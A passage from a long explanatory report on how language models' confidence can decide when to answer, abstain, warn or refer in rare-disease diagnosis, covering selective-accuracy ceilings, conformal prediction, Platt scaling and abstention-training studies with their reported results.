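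Telling a model the penalty for errors is not enough to make it withhold answers when it should. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models penalties from 0.1 to 100 points per error, and the size of the penalty hardly affected how often the models abstained. Explicitly instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

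The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a very hard academic exam with penalties of at least 10 points, this improved the scores of all ten models. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering, probably because they were overconfident. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence, for example, averaged 89%, and its calibration error was 0.50.

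Small open models respond just as poorly to a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* raised the threshold in the prompt from 50% to 90%, which should have made the models abstain much more often. The abstention rate changed by less than one percentage point when the prompt offered a set phrase for abstaining, and fell by 5.5 points when it didn't. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was correct. Four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they too scored worse than a model that never answers.

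It is therefore safer for software outside the model to apply the threshold. This guarantees that a higher threshold never leads to more answers, but not that the decisions are good. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, an outside threshold calibrated on one trivia dataset did worse on a second dataset than offering the models the set phrase, at least at the 75% threshold. A hospital that tunes its threshold on common diseases runs the same risk with ultra-rare ones.

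### The ceiling on selective accuracy

Withholding a model's least confident answers usually raises its selective accuracy, which is its accuracy on the answers it still gives. Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six models on two sets of scientific questions. The models differed little in accuracy, but withholding low-confidence answers cut errors substantially. They conclude that deciding when a model should answer often matters more than choosing the best model.

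For ultra-rare diseases, the choice of model has to come first, because a weak model may not have enough right answers to select from. Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the eight small models tested by Jiang and colleagues, was right for 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases. Out of 1,000 such patients, it would get 46 right. If a hospital wants it to endorse 100 diagnoses, then even a perfect confidence score could only put all 46 right ones among the 100. The other 54 would be wrong. In general, with accuracy *p* and coverage *c*,

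selective accuracy ≤ min(1, *p*/*c*)

To reach a target accuracy on the answers it gives, a model needs an overall accuracy of at least the target multiplied by the coverage, which is the share of questions it answers. For example, 50% selective accuracy at 10% coverage requires an overall accuracy of at least 5%. Recalibration or a new confidence score cannot remove this limit, because these methods only reorder the model's answers.

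| Model | Accuracy on ultra-rare diseases | Ceiling at 10% coverage | Passes for a 50% target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small models | 0.7–4.6% | 7–46% | No |
| OpenBioLLM-8B, MedGemma-27B, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 3.6–4.2% | 36–42% | No |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 6.7% | 67% | Yes |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 7.6% | 76% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro | 15.8–22.4% | 100% | Yes |

With the 80% target from the cost example, a model needs 8% accuracy, and only the DeepSeek models pass.

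The ceiling is exact for the patients tested but only an estimate for new ones. Llama-3.1-8B got about 43 of 939 patients right, and the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy is 3.4% to 6.1%. Its ceiling for new patients could be from 34% to 61%, and the interval would be wider if it allowed for several patients having the same disease. A model this close to the threshold might meet it on another sample of patients.

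If a model fails the test, a hospital can relax its requirements. Llama-3.1-8B could in principle reach 50% selective accuracy if it endorsed a diagnosis for no more than 9.2% of patients. Or the system could endorse a list of five diagnoses instead of one. Four of the eight small models pass the test this way, although a list that probably contains the answer is less useful to a doctor than a single diagnosis.

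### What passing does not show

Passing means only that the target is possible. At a coverage of 2% to 3%, Llama-3.1-8B's ceiling is 100% because it gave enough correct diagnoses to fill that share of cases, but only about 11% of the diagnoses it was most confident in were correct.

Jiang and colleagues applied the test to 29 pairings of a system with a group of cases, including some tasks outside diagnosis. Twenty-two passed for a 50% target at 10% coverage. Selecting cases by the system's own confidence reached the target in ten of these and missed it in five. In the other seven, too many cases had the same confidence to pick out the top tenth.

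Ties also explain part of the DeepSeek models' success on ultra-rare diseases. With random tie-breaking, only one of the three configurations reached the 50% target. The test is most useful for ruling out models before anyone spends time on their confidence scores.

### The top score and the gap to the runner-up

Conventional diagnostic programs give every disease a score for how well it fits the patient. The obvious way to choose which diagnoses to endorse is to take those with the highest scores, but the size of a score can depend on the patient as much as on the disease. A program that adds up matching findings will give high scores to many diseases when a doctor has recorded 30 findings, and low scores when there are only eight. Subtracting the second-best score from the best removes whatever the two have in common. Three imaginary patients show the difference:

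| Patient | Findings recorded | Best score | Second-best score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 62 | 61 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 25 | 12 | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Patient 1 has the highest score, but two diseases fit almost equally well, so the first could easily be wrong. Patient 2 has a larger gap between the scores of the top two diseases, which correctly indicates that the first is more reliable for patient 2.

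Jiang and colleagues tried both signals on Exomiser, which ranks genes and was right for 13.3% of the patients with ultra-rare diseases. Among the tenth of patients with the largest gaps, it was right for 29.0% (95% interval 18% to 43%). The top score didn't identify a unique top tenth because 228 patients shared the highest value. Accuracy ranged from zero to 4.3%, depending on which of them the researchers chose. A *p*-value that Exomiser also reports did little better, at 7.5%.

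The difference was even larger for the researchers' own phenotype-matching program. It was right in 46% of cases in the tenth with the highest scores and 81% in the tenth with the largest gaps. The number of recorded findings and how informative they were explained 92% of the variation in the top score. When the researchers subtracted an estimate of the part of the score that all the leading diseases shared, the top score did nearly as well as the gap. This supports their explanation, although they had to tune the adjustment after seeing the results. The 81% is uncertain because the program's disease profiles overlap with the test records, and it fell to 12% under the strictest correction for this overlap.

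How useful the gap is also depends on the units of the score. LIRICAL, another diagnostic program, reports each result as both a likelihood ratio and a probability. The two give the same ranking, but the gap was a slightly better signal than the top score when calculated from likelihood ratios and a much worse one when calculated from probabilities. For 80% of patients, the leading probability had reached the top of its range, so differences between strong candidates disappeared.

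Language models don't usually score a fixed list of diseases, so the gap rarely applies to them directly, but a hospital can run a phenotype-matching program alongside the model. For the small models, using the program's gap to decide which diagnoses to endorse gave far better diagnoses than using the models' own confidence, provided that the system also used the program's diagnosis when the program and the model disagreed strongly. For the DeepSeek models, the two methods performed too similarly to tell which was better.

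### When the right answer may be missing

Patient 3 in the table has a disease that isn't on the program's list. Every score for this patient is low, which suggests that nothing on the list fits. Ranking by the top score takes this into account and puts patient 3 last, but ranking by the gap ignores it and puts patient 3 above patient 1.

The patient records couldn't test this, because the right diagnosis was always on the program's list. Jiang and colleagues turned to a search task instead. A program ranked 5,183 scientific abstracts by their relevance to each of 300 claims, and the researchers hid some of the abstracts so that certain claims had no relevant one left. With a quarter hidden, the two signals had these AUROCs:

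| Question | Top score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Is the first abstract relevant? | 0.753 | 0.833 |
| Is any relevant abstract left? | 0.717 | 0.680 |

The gap was better than the top score at judging the first result but worse at detecting that the answer was missing. The same was true when a program matched disease names to a medical dictionary with some entries removed, but it depended on the scoring method. With one method, the gap beat the top score at detecting missing entries in two of three tests, contrary to the researchers' prediction. A third signal, which adjusted the top score for the wording of the query, beat both.

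Because Orphanet keeps adding diseases, a patient will sometimes have a disease that is not on a program's list. A system that uses the gap to decide which diagnoses to endorse needs a separate check for unlisted diseases, and nobody has yet tested such a check on patients with rare diseases.

### Why choosing a signal takes labeled cases

Jiang and colleagues proved by counterexample that a hospital cannot choose between the two signals just by looking at the scores its program already produces. In their example, the programs at two hospitals produce the same scores, and each is right for half of its patients. The top score and the gap are unrelated. The first hospital's program is right whenever the gap is above its median, while the second's is right whenever the top score is above its median.

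If both hospitals endorse the half of diagnoses with the largest gaps, the first gets all of them right and the second gets half of them right. The scores don't distinguish the hospitals, so each needs patients with confirmed diagnoses to find out which signal works. The proof does not rule out methods that use other information, such as the patients' records.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees that the set will contain the right one at a chosen rate. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inflated, because the method uses them only to rank the diagnoses.

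Suppose a clinic wants the sets to contain the right disease for 80% of patients. It takes nine earlier patients with confirmed diagnoses and looks up the probability the model gave to each patient's true disease: 95%, 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30%, 15% and 2%. The eighth-highest value is 15%, so each new patient's set includes every disease with a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns probabilities of 55% to disease A, 25% to disease B and 12% to disease C for a new patient, the set is A and B.

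The promise holds because the new patient's value is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions above, between or below the nine earlier values. In eight of the ten, it is at or above the eighth-highest value, so the set contains the true disease. For a larger calibration group of *n* patients and an allowed error rate *α*, the clinic uses the value in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, counting from the highest.

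A model can use the size of its conformal prediction set to decide whether to answer, for example by naming the disease when the set contains only one and recommending a referral when it contains 20. Machcha and colleagues used conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target on medical exam questions and found that models with larger sets tended to be less accurate. But the coverage guarantee is an average over all patients. One-disease sets, which doctors are most likely to act on, may be right less often than the target rate.

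Pontikos, Woof and colleagues (2025) applied the method to inherited retinal diseases, a group of rare diseases, in *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene*. Their program, which is not a language model, uses eye scans to predict which gene caused a patient's disease. Its sets of genes included the right one for 90.5% of patients, against a target of 90%, and held 8.1 genes on average.

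However, the program covers only 63 of the more than 270 genes known to cause such diseases. According to Pontikos and colleagues, those 63 account for over 90% of European patients with a known genetic cause. If one patient in ten had a disease caused by a different gene, the sets would never contain the right gene for those patients, and would contain it for only about 81% of patients overall.

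### Diseases absent from the calibration data

The argument about ten equally likely positions assumes that new patients come from the same mix as the earlier ones. This assumption is less safe for rare diseases, for two reasons.

The first problem arises when the sets can include only diseases that appeared in the clinic's data. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that the success rate then can't exceed the share of new patients whose disease is already in the data. In one of their examples, the data contain 100 cases and the next case has a 50% chance of belonging to a new category, so a method meant to succeed 90% of the time can succeed at most 50% of the time.

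A clinic can use the Good–Turing estimate to gauge the chance that its next patient has a disease not yet in its data. The estimate is the share of patients in the data who are the only one with their disease. The 145 hospital patients in *MIMIC-RD* had 120 different diseases, so at least 95 of them must have been the only one with theirs. By this estimate, at least about two-thirds of new patients would have a disease not yet in the data, and sets of candidate diagnoses limited to the diseases seen so far would include the right one for about a third of new patients at best.

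Xie and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding a "joker" to the set when the patient may have a disease not seen before. The joker means that a doctor should look beyond the listed diseases, though it doesn't identify the new one.

The second problem remains even if the model can name every disease in Orphanet. As with calibration, a good average can hide failures on rare diseases. If the sets contain the right disease for 95% of 900 patients with more common diseases and 45% of 100 patients with ultra-rare ones, the overall rate is exactly 90%. A separate threshold for each disease would fix this, but setting one requires data from earlier patients with that disease. When there are none, according to *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026), some existing methods include every possible answer in the set, which makes it useless, and others use the shared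 threshold. The paper's own method predicts a threshold from the structure of the model. It raised the success rate on the worst-served category by about six percentage points on a large collection of photographs, but not at all on one collection with many rare species.

Jiang and colleagues set a threshold for their phenotype-matching program on some diseases and applied it to others. The error rate exceeded the guaranteed limit in 11% to 44% of trials, depending on the setup. When the same diseases could be used both to set the threshold and to test it, the error rate exceeded the limit in 13% to 23% of trials.

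### The number of patients needed for a guarantee

A clinic may want a guarantee that, for example, at least 80% of the diagnoses the system endorses are right. Jiang and colleagues estimated that, to be 90% sure of meeting this target with their program, they would need about 2,660 patients with endorsed diagnoses. If the program endorses diagnoses for 10% of patients, that requires about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases, more than five times as many as Phenopacket Store contains.

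The number is probably so large because the program's measured accuracy on the tenth of patients it endorsed, 81%, is barely above the target. Guaranteeing 70% would take only about 50 endorsed patients, or roughly 500 in total. Both figures treat patients as independent. Patients with the same disease tend to get the same result, so the real requirement is higher, and testing more patients with familiar diseases can't guarantee performance on new ones. Any threshold a hospital sets today for ultra-rare diseases is an estimate that it needs to keep checking against confirmed diagnoses.

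### Patients who never get an endorsed answer

A cautious threshold withholds right answers as well as wrong ones. In the full group of 4,780 patients with ultra-rare diseases, the phenotype-matching program endorsed its diagnoses for a tenth of the patients. It was right for 81% of them and 19% of the rest. Because the rest were so numerous, a system that hid every diagnosis it didn't endorse would hide about two-thirds of the right ones. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by showing every diagnosis and marking the endorsed ones, though doctors may misread a missing mark.

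In the sample of 2,000 patients with diseases of any prevalence, the program endorsed none of the diagnoses for the 217 patients who had only one or two recorded findings. It endorsed about a quarter of the diagnoses for patients with more than 15 findings.

The program was not much less accurate for patients with few findings (19.4%) than for those with eight to 11 (24.0%). Patients with few findings missed out on answers because the gap used to decide when to answer tends to grow as doctors record more findings. Patients are most likely to have few findings if they are at a first appointment, see a general practitioner or are in a hospital that keeps brief records, and these patients may need help the most.

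Correcting the score for the number and kind of findings would reduce this inequality, but the researchers' best correction lowered the accuracy of the endorsed tenth from 81% to 71%. They leave open whether the reduction in inequality justifies the loss of accuracy. At a minimum, evaluators should report coverage separately for patients with few findings and patients with many.

Endorsing a diagnosis also carries risks. Across diseases of every prevalence, 71% of the diagnoses the program endorsed were correct. The other 29% could have led to unnecessary tests for patients and their relatives.

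### Refusing, warning, asking and referring

A system that doesn't endorse an answer can still respond in several ways.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A wrong answer could do harm before anyone checks it, as with a child's drug dose | The patient learns nothing and may ask a less careful chatbot |
| Answer with a warning | The answer is easy to check and a mistake would do little harm | People may ignore the warning, especially if every answer has one |
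| Ask for more information | A missing detail or test result could change the answer | Tests cost money and time |
| Refer to a specialist | A serious rare disease is plausible but no diagnosis reaches the threshold | Unneeded referrals lengthen the wait for everyone |

Asking for more information can help more than adjusting the threshold, because it can improve the model's answer. In *RareLens*, GPT-5's first diagnosis was right for 57% of patients with information from a first visit, and for 81% once it also had laboratory and scan results. If a correct diagnosis scores 1 point and an error loses 4, endorsing every diagnosis would lose about 114 points per 100 patients at the first visit and gain 5 after the tests. Tests may help less in practice, since many of the cases come from published reports, where results tend to be unusually clear.

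Some systems can ask for more information before answering. *DoC* (2026) describes MediQ, which decides at each step whether to answer or ask the patient another question. *MoBayes* (2026) updates the probability of each disease during the conversation and gives a diagnosis only when the probability is above a set threshold. On 50 test cases, it was more accurate at every level of coverage than comparison systems that decided for themselves when to abstain. Fifty cases are too few to show how well it would work for rare diseases.

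The model should stop asking questions when no realistic answer or test result could move its confidence across the threshold, because more questions would only delay the patient.

A referral requires only a high enough chance that the patient has *some* rare disease, not a diagnosis, so it needs its own threshold. If missing such a disease is nine times as bad as an unneeded referral, the system should refer anyone with at least a 10% chance of having one.

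At its chosen threshold, the screening model in *RareLens* detected 78% of patients with a rare disease and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the others. Suppose a clinic where 50 of every 1,000 patients have a rare disease referred everyone the model flagged. Specialists would see about 101 of every 1,000 patients, 39 with a rare disease and 62 without one. The other 11 patients with a rare disease would not be referred.

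One reply can combine several of these responses. Suppose the mother from the earlier example reports anemia and a low platelet count but has no kidney results, and the model gives atypical hemolytic uremic syndrome a 55% probability. That is too low for the model to endorse the diagnosis if the threshold is 80%. But the disease can destroy the kidneys quickly, so refusing to answer could be as dangerous as giving a wrong diagnosis. The model should tell her that these blood results together need urgent medical care, name the kidney tests that would help confirm or rule out the syndrome, and mention it as a possibility to raise with the doctors.

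## Improving confidence by recalibration, training and retrieval

A threshold for withholding answers works only if the model's confidence is reliable. When that confidence is misleading on rare diseases, the remedies depend on what data and access the user has. Anyone with a set of diagnosed cases can rescale the percentages a model states, and anyone who can add text to the prompt can supply documents. Training usually requires a model whose weights the user can change.

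### Rescaling stated percentages

*Platt scaling* corrects each stated confidence with a formula that has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

log-odds(corrected) = *a* × log-odds(stated) + *b*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This recalibration method multiplies the log-odds of the model's stated confidence by *a*, adds *b*, and converts the result back to a percentage. Software picks the *a* and *b* that make the corrected percentages fit a set of cases with known answers. For example, if a model is right 75% of the time when it states 90%, and 50% of the time when it states 60%, then *a* is about 0.61 and *b* about −0.25. The formula then turns a stated 80% into 65%. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the evaluator has to cap it first, perhaps at 99%.

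As long as *a* is positive, the correction keeps claims in the same order of confidence, so it can't move a right claim above a wrong one or separate claims that share a percentage. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) applied Platt scaling to the confidence of Kimi K2.6, an open model, on hospital cases. The Brier score improved from 0.219 to 0.124, but the AUROC stayed at 0.686.

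Each model needs its own correction. With the same prompt, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three question sets that Li and colleagues used, while Kimi K2.6 was underconfident on all three.

The labeled cases also have to resemble the cases the model will be used on. For example, a formula fitted to Qwen-32B's results on less-rare diseases in the test by Jiang and colleagues would lower the model's average confidence from around 80% to about 41%. That would still be 37 points too high for ultra-rare diseases, where only about 4% of its diagnoses were right. The model's token probabilities would also still favor wrong diagnoses of these diseases.

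Fitting a separate recalibration formula for ultra-rare diseases is easy for factual questions, because they name the disease. It is harder for diagnosis, because nobody knows in advance whether the patient's disease is ultra-rare. The evaluator can group cases only by what is known at the time, such as the model's diagnosis. If the model diagnoses a common disease in a patient who has an ultra-rare one, the system will apply the wrong formula.

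### Supplying missing knowledge

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and adding the most relevant passages to the prompt. It can supply knowledge the model is missing if the collection covers the disease. *Assessing and Enhancing Large Language Models in Rare Disease Question-answering* argues that the usual medical sources, including PubMed, textbooks and Wikipedia, lack comprehensive knowledge of rare diseases. The project released its own collection, ReCOP, to fill that gap.

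In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of the 121 diseases in China's first rare-disease catalog and counted an answer as correct if the disease was among the model's six suggestions. Retrieval raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, from 47.9% to 79.3%.

However, the documents were ChatGPT-4o's own answers to the same 121 descriptions. For each description, the system retrieved the closest answer, and Qwen2.5-7B usually repeated its main diagnosis. The experiment therefore measured how well a small model copies supplied answers, not how much retrieval would help with a new patient. ChatGPT-4o had got 12 diseases wrong, and the researchers deliberately left those errors in. Qwen2.5-7B got those cases wrong too. It also misdiagnosed a glycogen storage disease that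 it had diagnosed correctly without retrieval, even though ChatGPT-4o's answer for that case was correct.

*Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) gave a general model a list of candidate diseases instead of documents, along with the patient's details. When a small specialized model produced the list, the right rare disease appeared more often among the general model's first five suggestions. The improvement was smaller when GPT-4o produced the list, presumably because it had learned less about rare diseases than the specialized model had. Even with good candidates, the rare disease was seldom the first suggestion, so a system that endorses only its first diagnosis would gain less than the top-five results suggest.

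None of these accuracy figures measures how confidence changes. Yang and colleagues name better calibration as one aim of connecting RareSeek-R1 to a database that links genes, variants, findings and diseases. But retrieved text could raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy, for example if the text describes a similar patient who had a different disease.

### Abstention after a search

A search may find nothing or a false source, such as the bixonimania preprints. For a real ultra-rare disease, it will often find papers that cover related diseases but don't answer the question.

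*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 general questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable half, eight of the nine models abstained less often with search. The abstention rate fell by about six percentage points on average (seven in the study's own summary), but much of that came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 61% to 28%. The average fall among the other eight was about 2.5 points. Search therefore did little harm to abstention for most models, though abstention was already poor without it.

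Models did worst on questions with a missing detail, where average abstention fell from 28% to 22%. Some of these were medical questions from MediQ that left out details about the patient, which a search could not supply.

Abstention varied greatly with what the search found. Six models abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when all the relevant documents seemed to support an answer, but on 89% to 99% when all of them indicated that the question had no answer. Part of this difference may come from the questions themselves, since a famous unsolved problem is easier to recognize and more likely to have an article that calls it unsolved. When the researchers added invented documents indicating that the questions had no answer, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search ranked those documents too low.

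Only 13% to 22% of the documents the searches returned indicated that a question had no answer. Such documents are probably even scarcer for rare diseases, because papers seldom list what nobody has measured. Orphanet does mark some prevalence entries as "unknown", and a retrieval system for rare diseases should include those entries, along with any dated list of questions known to be unanswered.

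Changing the prompt helped more than adding documents. Xie and colleagues tried telling the models they could abstain, showing them examples, and having them first judge whether the question was answerable. Average abstention rose from 50% to between 60% and 63%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points.

GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on an unanswerable question when it came after a series of answerable ones. A parent may well ask a chatbot several questions with known answers before asking about life expectancy, so a test of single questions could overstate how often the chatbot will abstain when the answer is unknown.

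### Rewarding accurate percentages

Someone who can train the model can reward it for stating accurate percentages. Arora and colleagues describe one such method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

reward = *y* − (*y* − *q*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the model's Brier score on that question. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses only 0.01. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out to

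*p*² − (*p* − *q*)²

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability that its answer is correct, and this maximum rises with *p*. The reward therefore doesn't favor giving bad answers just to report low confidence in them accurately.

Wang, Luo and colleagues found that, in practice, models rarely try low percentages and so seldom learn to use them. This problem should be worse for ultra-rare diseases, where the right percentage is often below 20%.

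### Training with more and less evidence

Li and colleagues avoid stated percentages altogether. Their method, SuffiCE, trains a model to predict whether it will answer correctly *before* it answers, from whatever evidence it has so far. It works as follows:

1. **Make several versions of each case.** Every version includes the patient's history. Some add the physical examination, some add scans or other tests, and one contains everything.
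2. **Sample answers.** The original model diagnoses each version ten times.
3. **Measure success.** If seven of the ten diagnoses are right, the target for that version is 70%.
4. **Ask whether the evidence is enough.** The prompt offers two replies: A, to answer now, or S, to seek more information. The probability of A relative to S is the confidence.
5. **Train.** An algorithm adjusts a small set of added weights to bring that confidence closer to the target. It uses cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score.

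The training acts directly on the probability of A, so the model doesn't have to produce the right percentage by chance before it can learn from it. Using several versions of each case also matters. In a comparison with Qwen3.5-9B, training only on complete cases gave worse results on every measure, because the model learned which cases were hard but not the effect of missing evidence.

The table shows Kimi K2.6's results on two sets of medical cases. MIMIC contains hospital admissions for appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis and pancreatitis, and the model had to choose among the four. The MedQA cases come from US licensing exam questions, and the model had to name the diagnosis itself.

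| Source of confidence | MIMIC: Brier score | MIMIC: AUROC | MedQA: Brier score | MedQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, before training | 0.219 | 0.686 | 0.223 | 0.707 |
| Stated percentage | 0.131 | 0.686 | 0.162 | 0.650 |
| Platt scaling | 0.124 | 0.686 | 0.150 | 0.707 |
| SuffiCE | 0.105 | 0.844 | 0.141 | 0.795 |

SuffiCE did best throughout, but its Brier score on MedQA was only slightly better than that of Platt scaling, which is much simpler. Its clearer advantage is in discrimination. (These Brier scores compare confidence with the success rate over ten answers, so they aren't comparable with scores based on single answers.)

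One MedQA case shows what the training changes. A two-day-old boy is vomiting bile and has not passed stool. He has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells, and only a biopsy can confirm it. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Evidence shown | Right answers out of 10 | Confidence before training | Confidence with SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 96% | 50% |
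| History and X-ray | 4 | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 100% | 97% |

Before training, the model was almost certain regardless of the information it was given. After training with SuffiCE, its confidence jumped only when the biopsy was added, although it was still 30 points too high with the history alone.

Li and colleagues kept the MedQA diagnoses used for testing out of the training data, so the method can work on diagnoses it was not trained on. But they did not choose their cases for rarity, and the test diagnoses came from the same exam as the training diagnoses and were probably about as hard.

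Calibration was worse when the test questions differed in difficulty from the training questions. Qwen3.5-9B was right 81% of the time on MIMIC and 50% on MedQA. After training on MIMIC, it was overconfident on MedQA, with a Brier score of 0.189 compared with 0.107 after training on MedQA itself. After training on MedQA, it was underconfident on MIMIC, and its Brier score was worse than with no training (0.167 compared with 0.124). In both directions, though, it ranked cases better than the untrained model.

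The same would probably happen with ultra-rare diseases, where accuracy can drop much more. SuffiCE trained on ordinary cases might rank a model's ultra-rare diagnoses more usefully but give them confidence percentages that are far too high. If the ranking is good, Platt scaling on a small set of ultra-rare cases could then correct the percentages.

SuffiCE may also suit hospitals that can't change the model they use. Li and colleagues trained separate Qwen models to predict how often Kimi K2.6 would be right. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, matched or beat the estimates Kimi itself was trained to give, as measured by Brier score. This approach requires graded answers from the main model but not access to its weights, so it could in principle work with a commercial chatbot.

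### Rewarding "I don't know"

A developer can also train the model to abstain on its own. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical entrance exam questions with an extra option, "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and abstaining earned an amount that the researchers varied.

| Model | Points for abstaining | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
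|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | Before training | 65% | 27% | 7% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0 | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.3 | 48% | 10% | 41% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | Before training | 45% | 49% | 7% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.25 | 46% | 46% | 7% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0 | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With a reward of 0.3 points for abstaining, Qwen-3-4B lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful errors are. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the trained and untrained versions both score about 38 points per 100 questions. If a wrong answer loses four times as many, the untrained version scores about −44 and the trained one about 7. The test set had only around 100 questions, so the trained version's true error rate could be from about 6% to 18%.

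Granite-3.3-2B ended up never answering because the reward favored abstaining. Without the option to abstain, it was right 47% of the time, so answering every question would lose about 0.06 points per question, while abstaining on every question earns 0.3. Always abstaining is therefore the best strategy unless the model can identify which questions it will get right.

A model that nearly always abstains may not recover. Arora and colleagues proved that, under standard training, the learning signal fades as one kind of outcome becomes dominant. The model almost never tries an answer, so it almost never receives the higher reward that some answers would earn. In a simple maze task, two common training methods reached 100% abstention within a few steps. Training worked better when the reward for abstaining was lower than the model's success rate. For an ultra-rare disease that a model diagnoses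 correctly 4% of the time, that would mean a reward below 0.04.

Their alternative, GracefulRL, uses logarithms to keep the signal alive. It maximizes

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(chance of avoiding an error)

where *c*, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. If the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the training keeps pushing the model to try. On a hard math exam, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, and successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Nobody appears to have tried the method on medical questions.

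### Training for accuracy and withholding answers afterwards

Language models may not need training to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) trains a model only to answer correctly, then uses a separate confidence score to withhold the answers that score lowest. The paper compares this method, called TAPS, with three ways of training abstention, using three models and three sets of general factual questions. For a fair comparison, it sets TAPS's threshold so that TAPS answers the same share of questions as each of the other methods.

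The best-performing version of TAPS took its confidence from a classifier trained on the model's activations. Its average error rate on the questions it answered was 8.1 percentage points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. It was only 1.5 points lower than that of TruthRL, the strongest rival, and TAPS won 17 of their 27 comparisons, so the two performed similarly. But TAPS has a practical advantage because users can change how often it answers by moving the threshold. When the researchers retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

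Zhang and colleagues also found that 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model had got wrong. Semantic entropy, applied to the original model without any training, did equally well at 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that it had learned to answer more questions correctly.

The adjustable threshold is a strong argument for using this approach with rare diseases, because some claims need more caution than others. However, accuracy training sometimes made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially in Llama-3.1-8B, so a hospital that updates its model should refit the classifier and set the threshold again.

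### Flagging unmet diagnostic criteria

The methods so far base uncertainty on how often the model is right. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, instead trained models to check whether a patient's notes meet the official criteria for a diagnosis. If the notes fall short, the model should name the most likely disease, flag the case as uncertain and explain what is missing.

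To build the ConfiDx models, researchers collected criteria for 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system. They marked the relevant evidence in hospital notes, mostly with software, and hid some of it in half of the notes. They then trained four open models with 70 billion parameters on 12 of the diseases. Training raised the share of incomplete notes that the models flagged from at most 6% to between 59% and 66%.

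On the six diseases left out of training, the average score rose from 4.6% to 47.1%. This score ignores false alarms, so the rise alone doesn't show that the skill carries over to new diseases. A second published score, F1, also counts complete notes that a model wrongly flags. A rough calculation from the two scores implies that ConfiDx flagged about 42% of the complete notes for those diseases, compared with about 20% for the best version on familiar ones. This suggests that the models flagged far more notes on unseen diseases than before but could barely tell incomplete notes from complete ones.

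ConfiDx may be more useful alongside a doctor. In 200 cases of the unseen diseases, experts gave the model their diagnosis and then saw its output. One group of experts recognized uncertainty 10.7% better with this help than without it. The experts' diagnoses were usually right, which probably made it easier for the model to apply the correct criteria.

The study excluded diseases without clear diagnostic criteria. That rules out many ultra-rare diseases, since two published patients are rarely enough to establish criteria. For those diseases, a model would need a different standard, such as whether the patient has the findings that every published case shares.

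### Testing each remedy on unseen diseases

Every remedy should be tested on diseases that weren't used to fit it. A random split of patients doesn't ensure this, because patients with the same disease will end up in both the fitting and test sets. The evaluator should split by disease, keep close subtypes together, and reserve some ultra-rare diseases for the final test. The original model will still have been trained on text about most of the held-out diseases. Only diseases first described after its training data ends will be new to it.

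| Remedy | Test on unseen diseases | Result that would show it works |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Fit the formula on some diseases and apply it to ultra-rare ones left out | Average confidence close to accuracy on the ultra-rare diseases |
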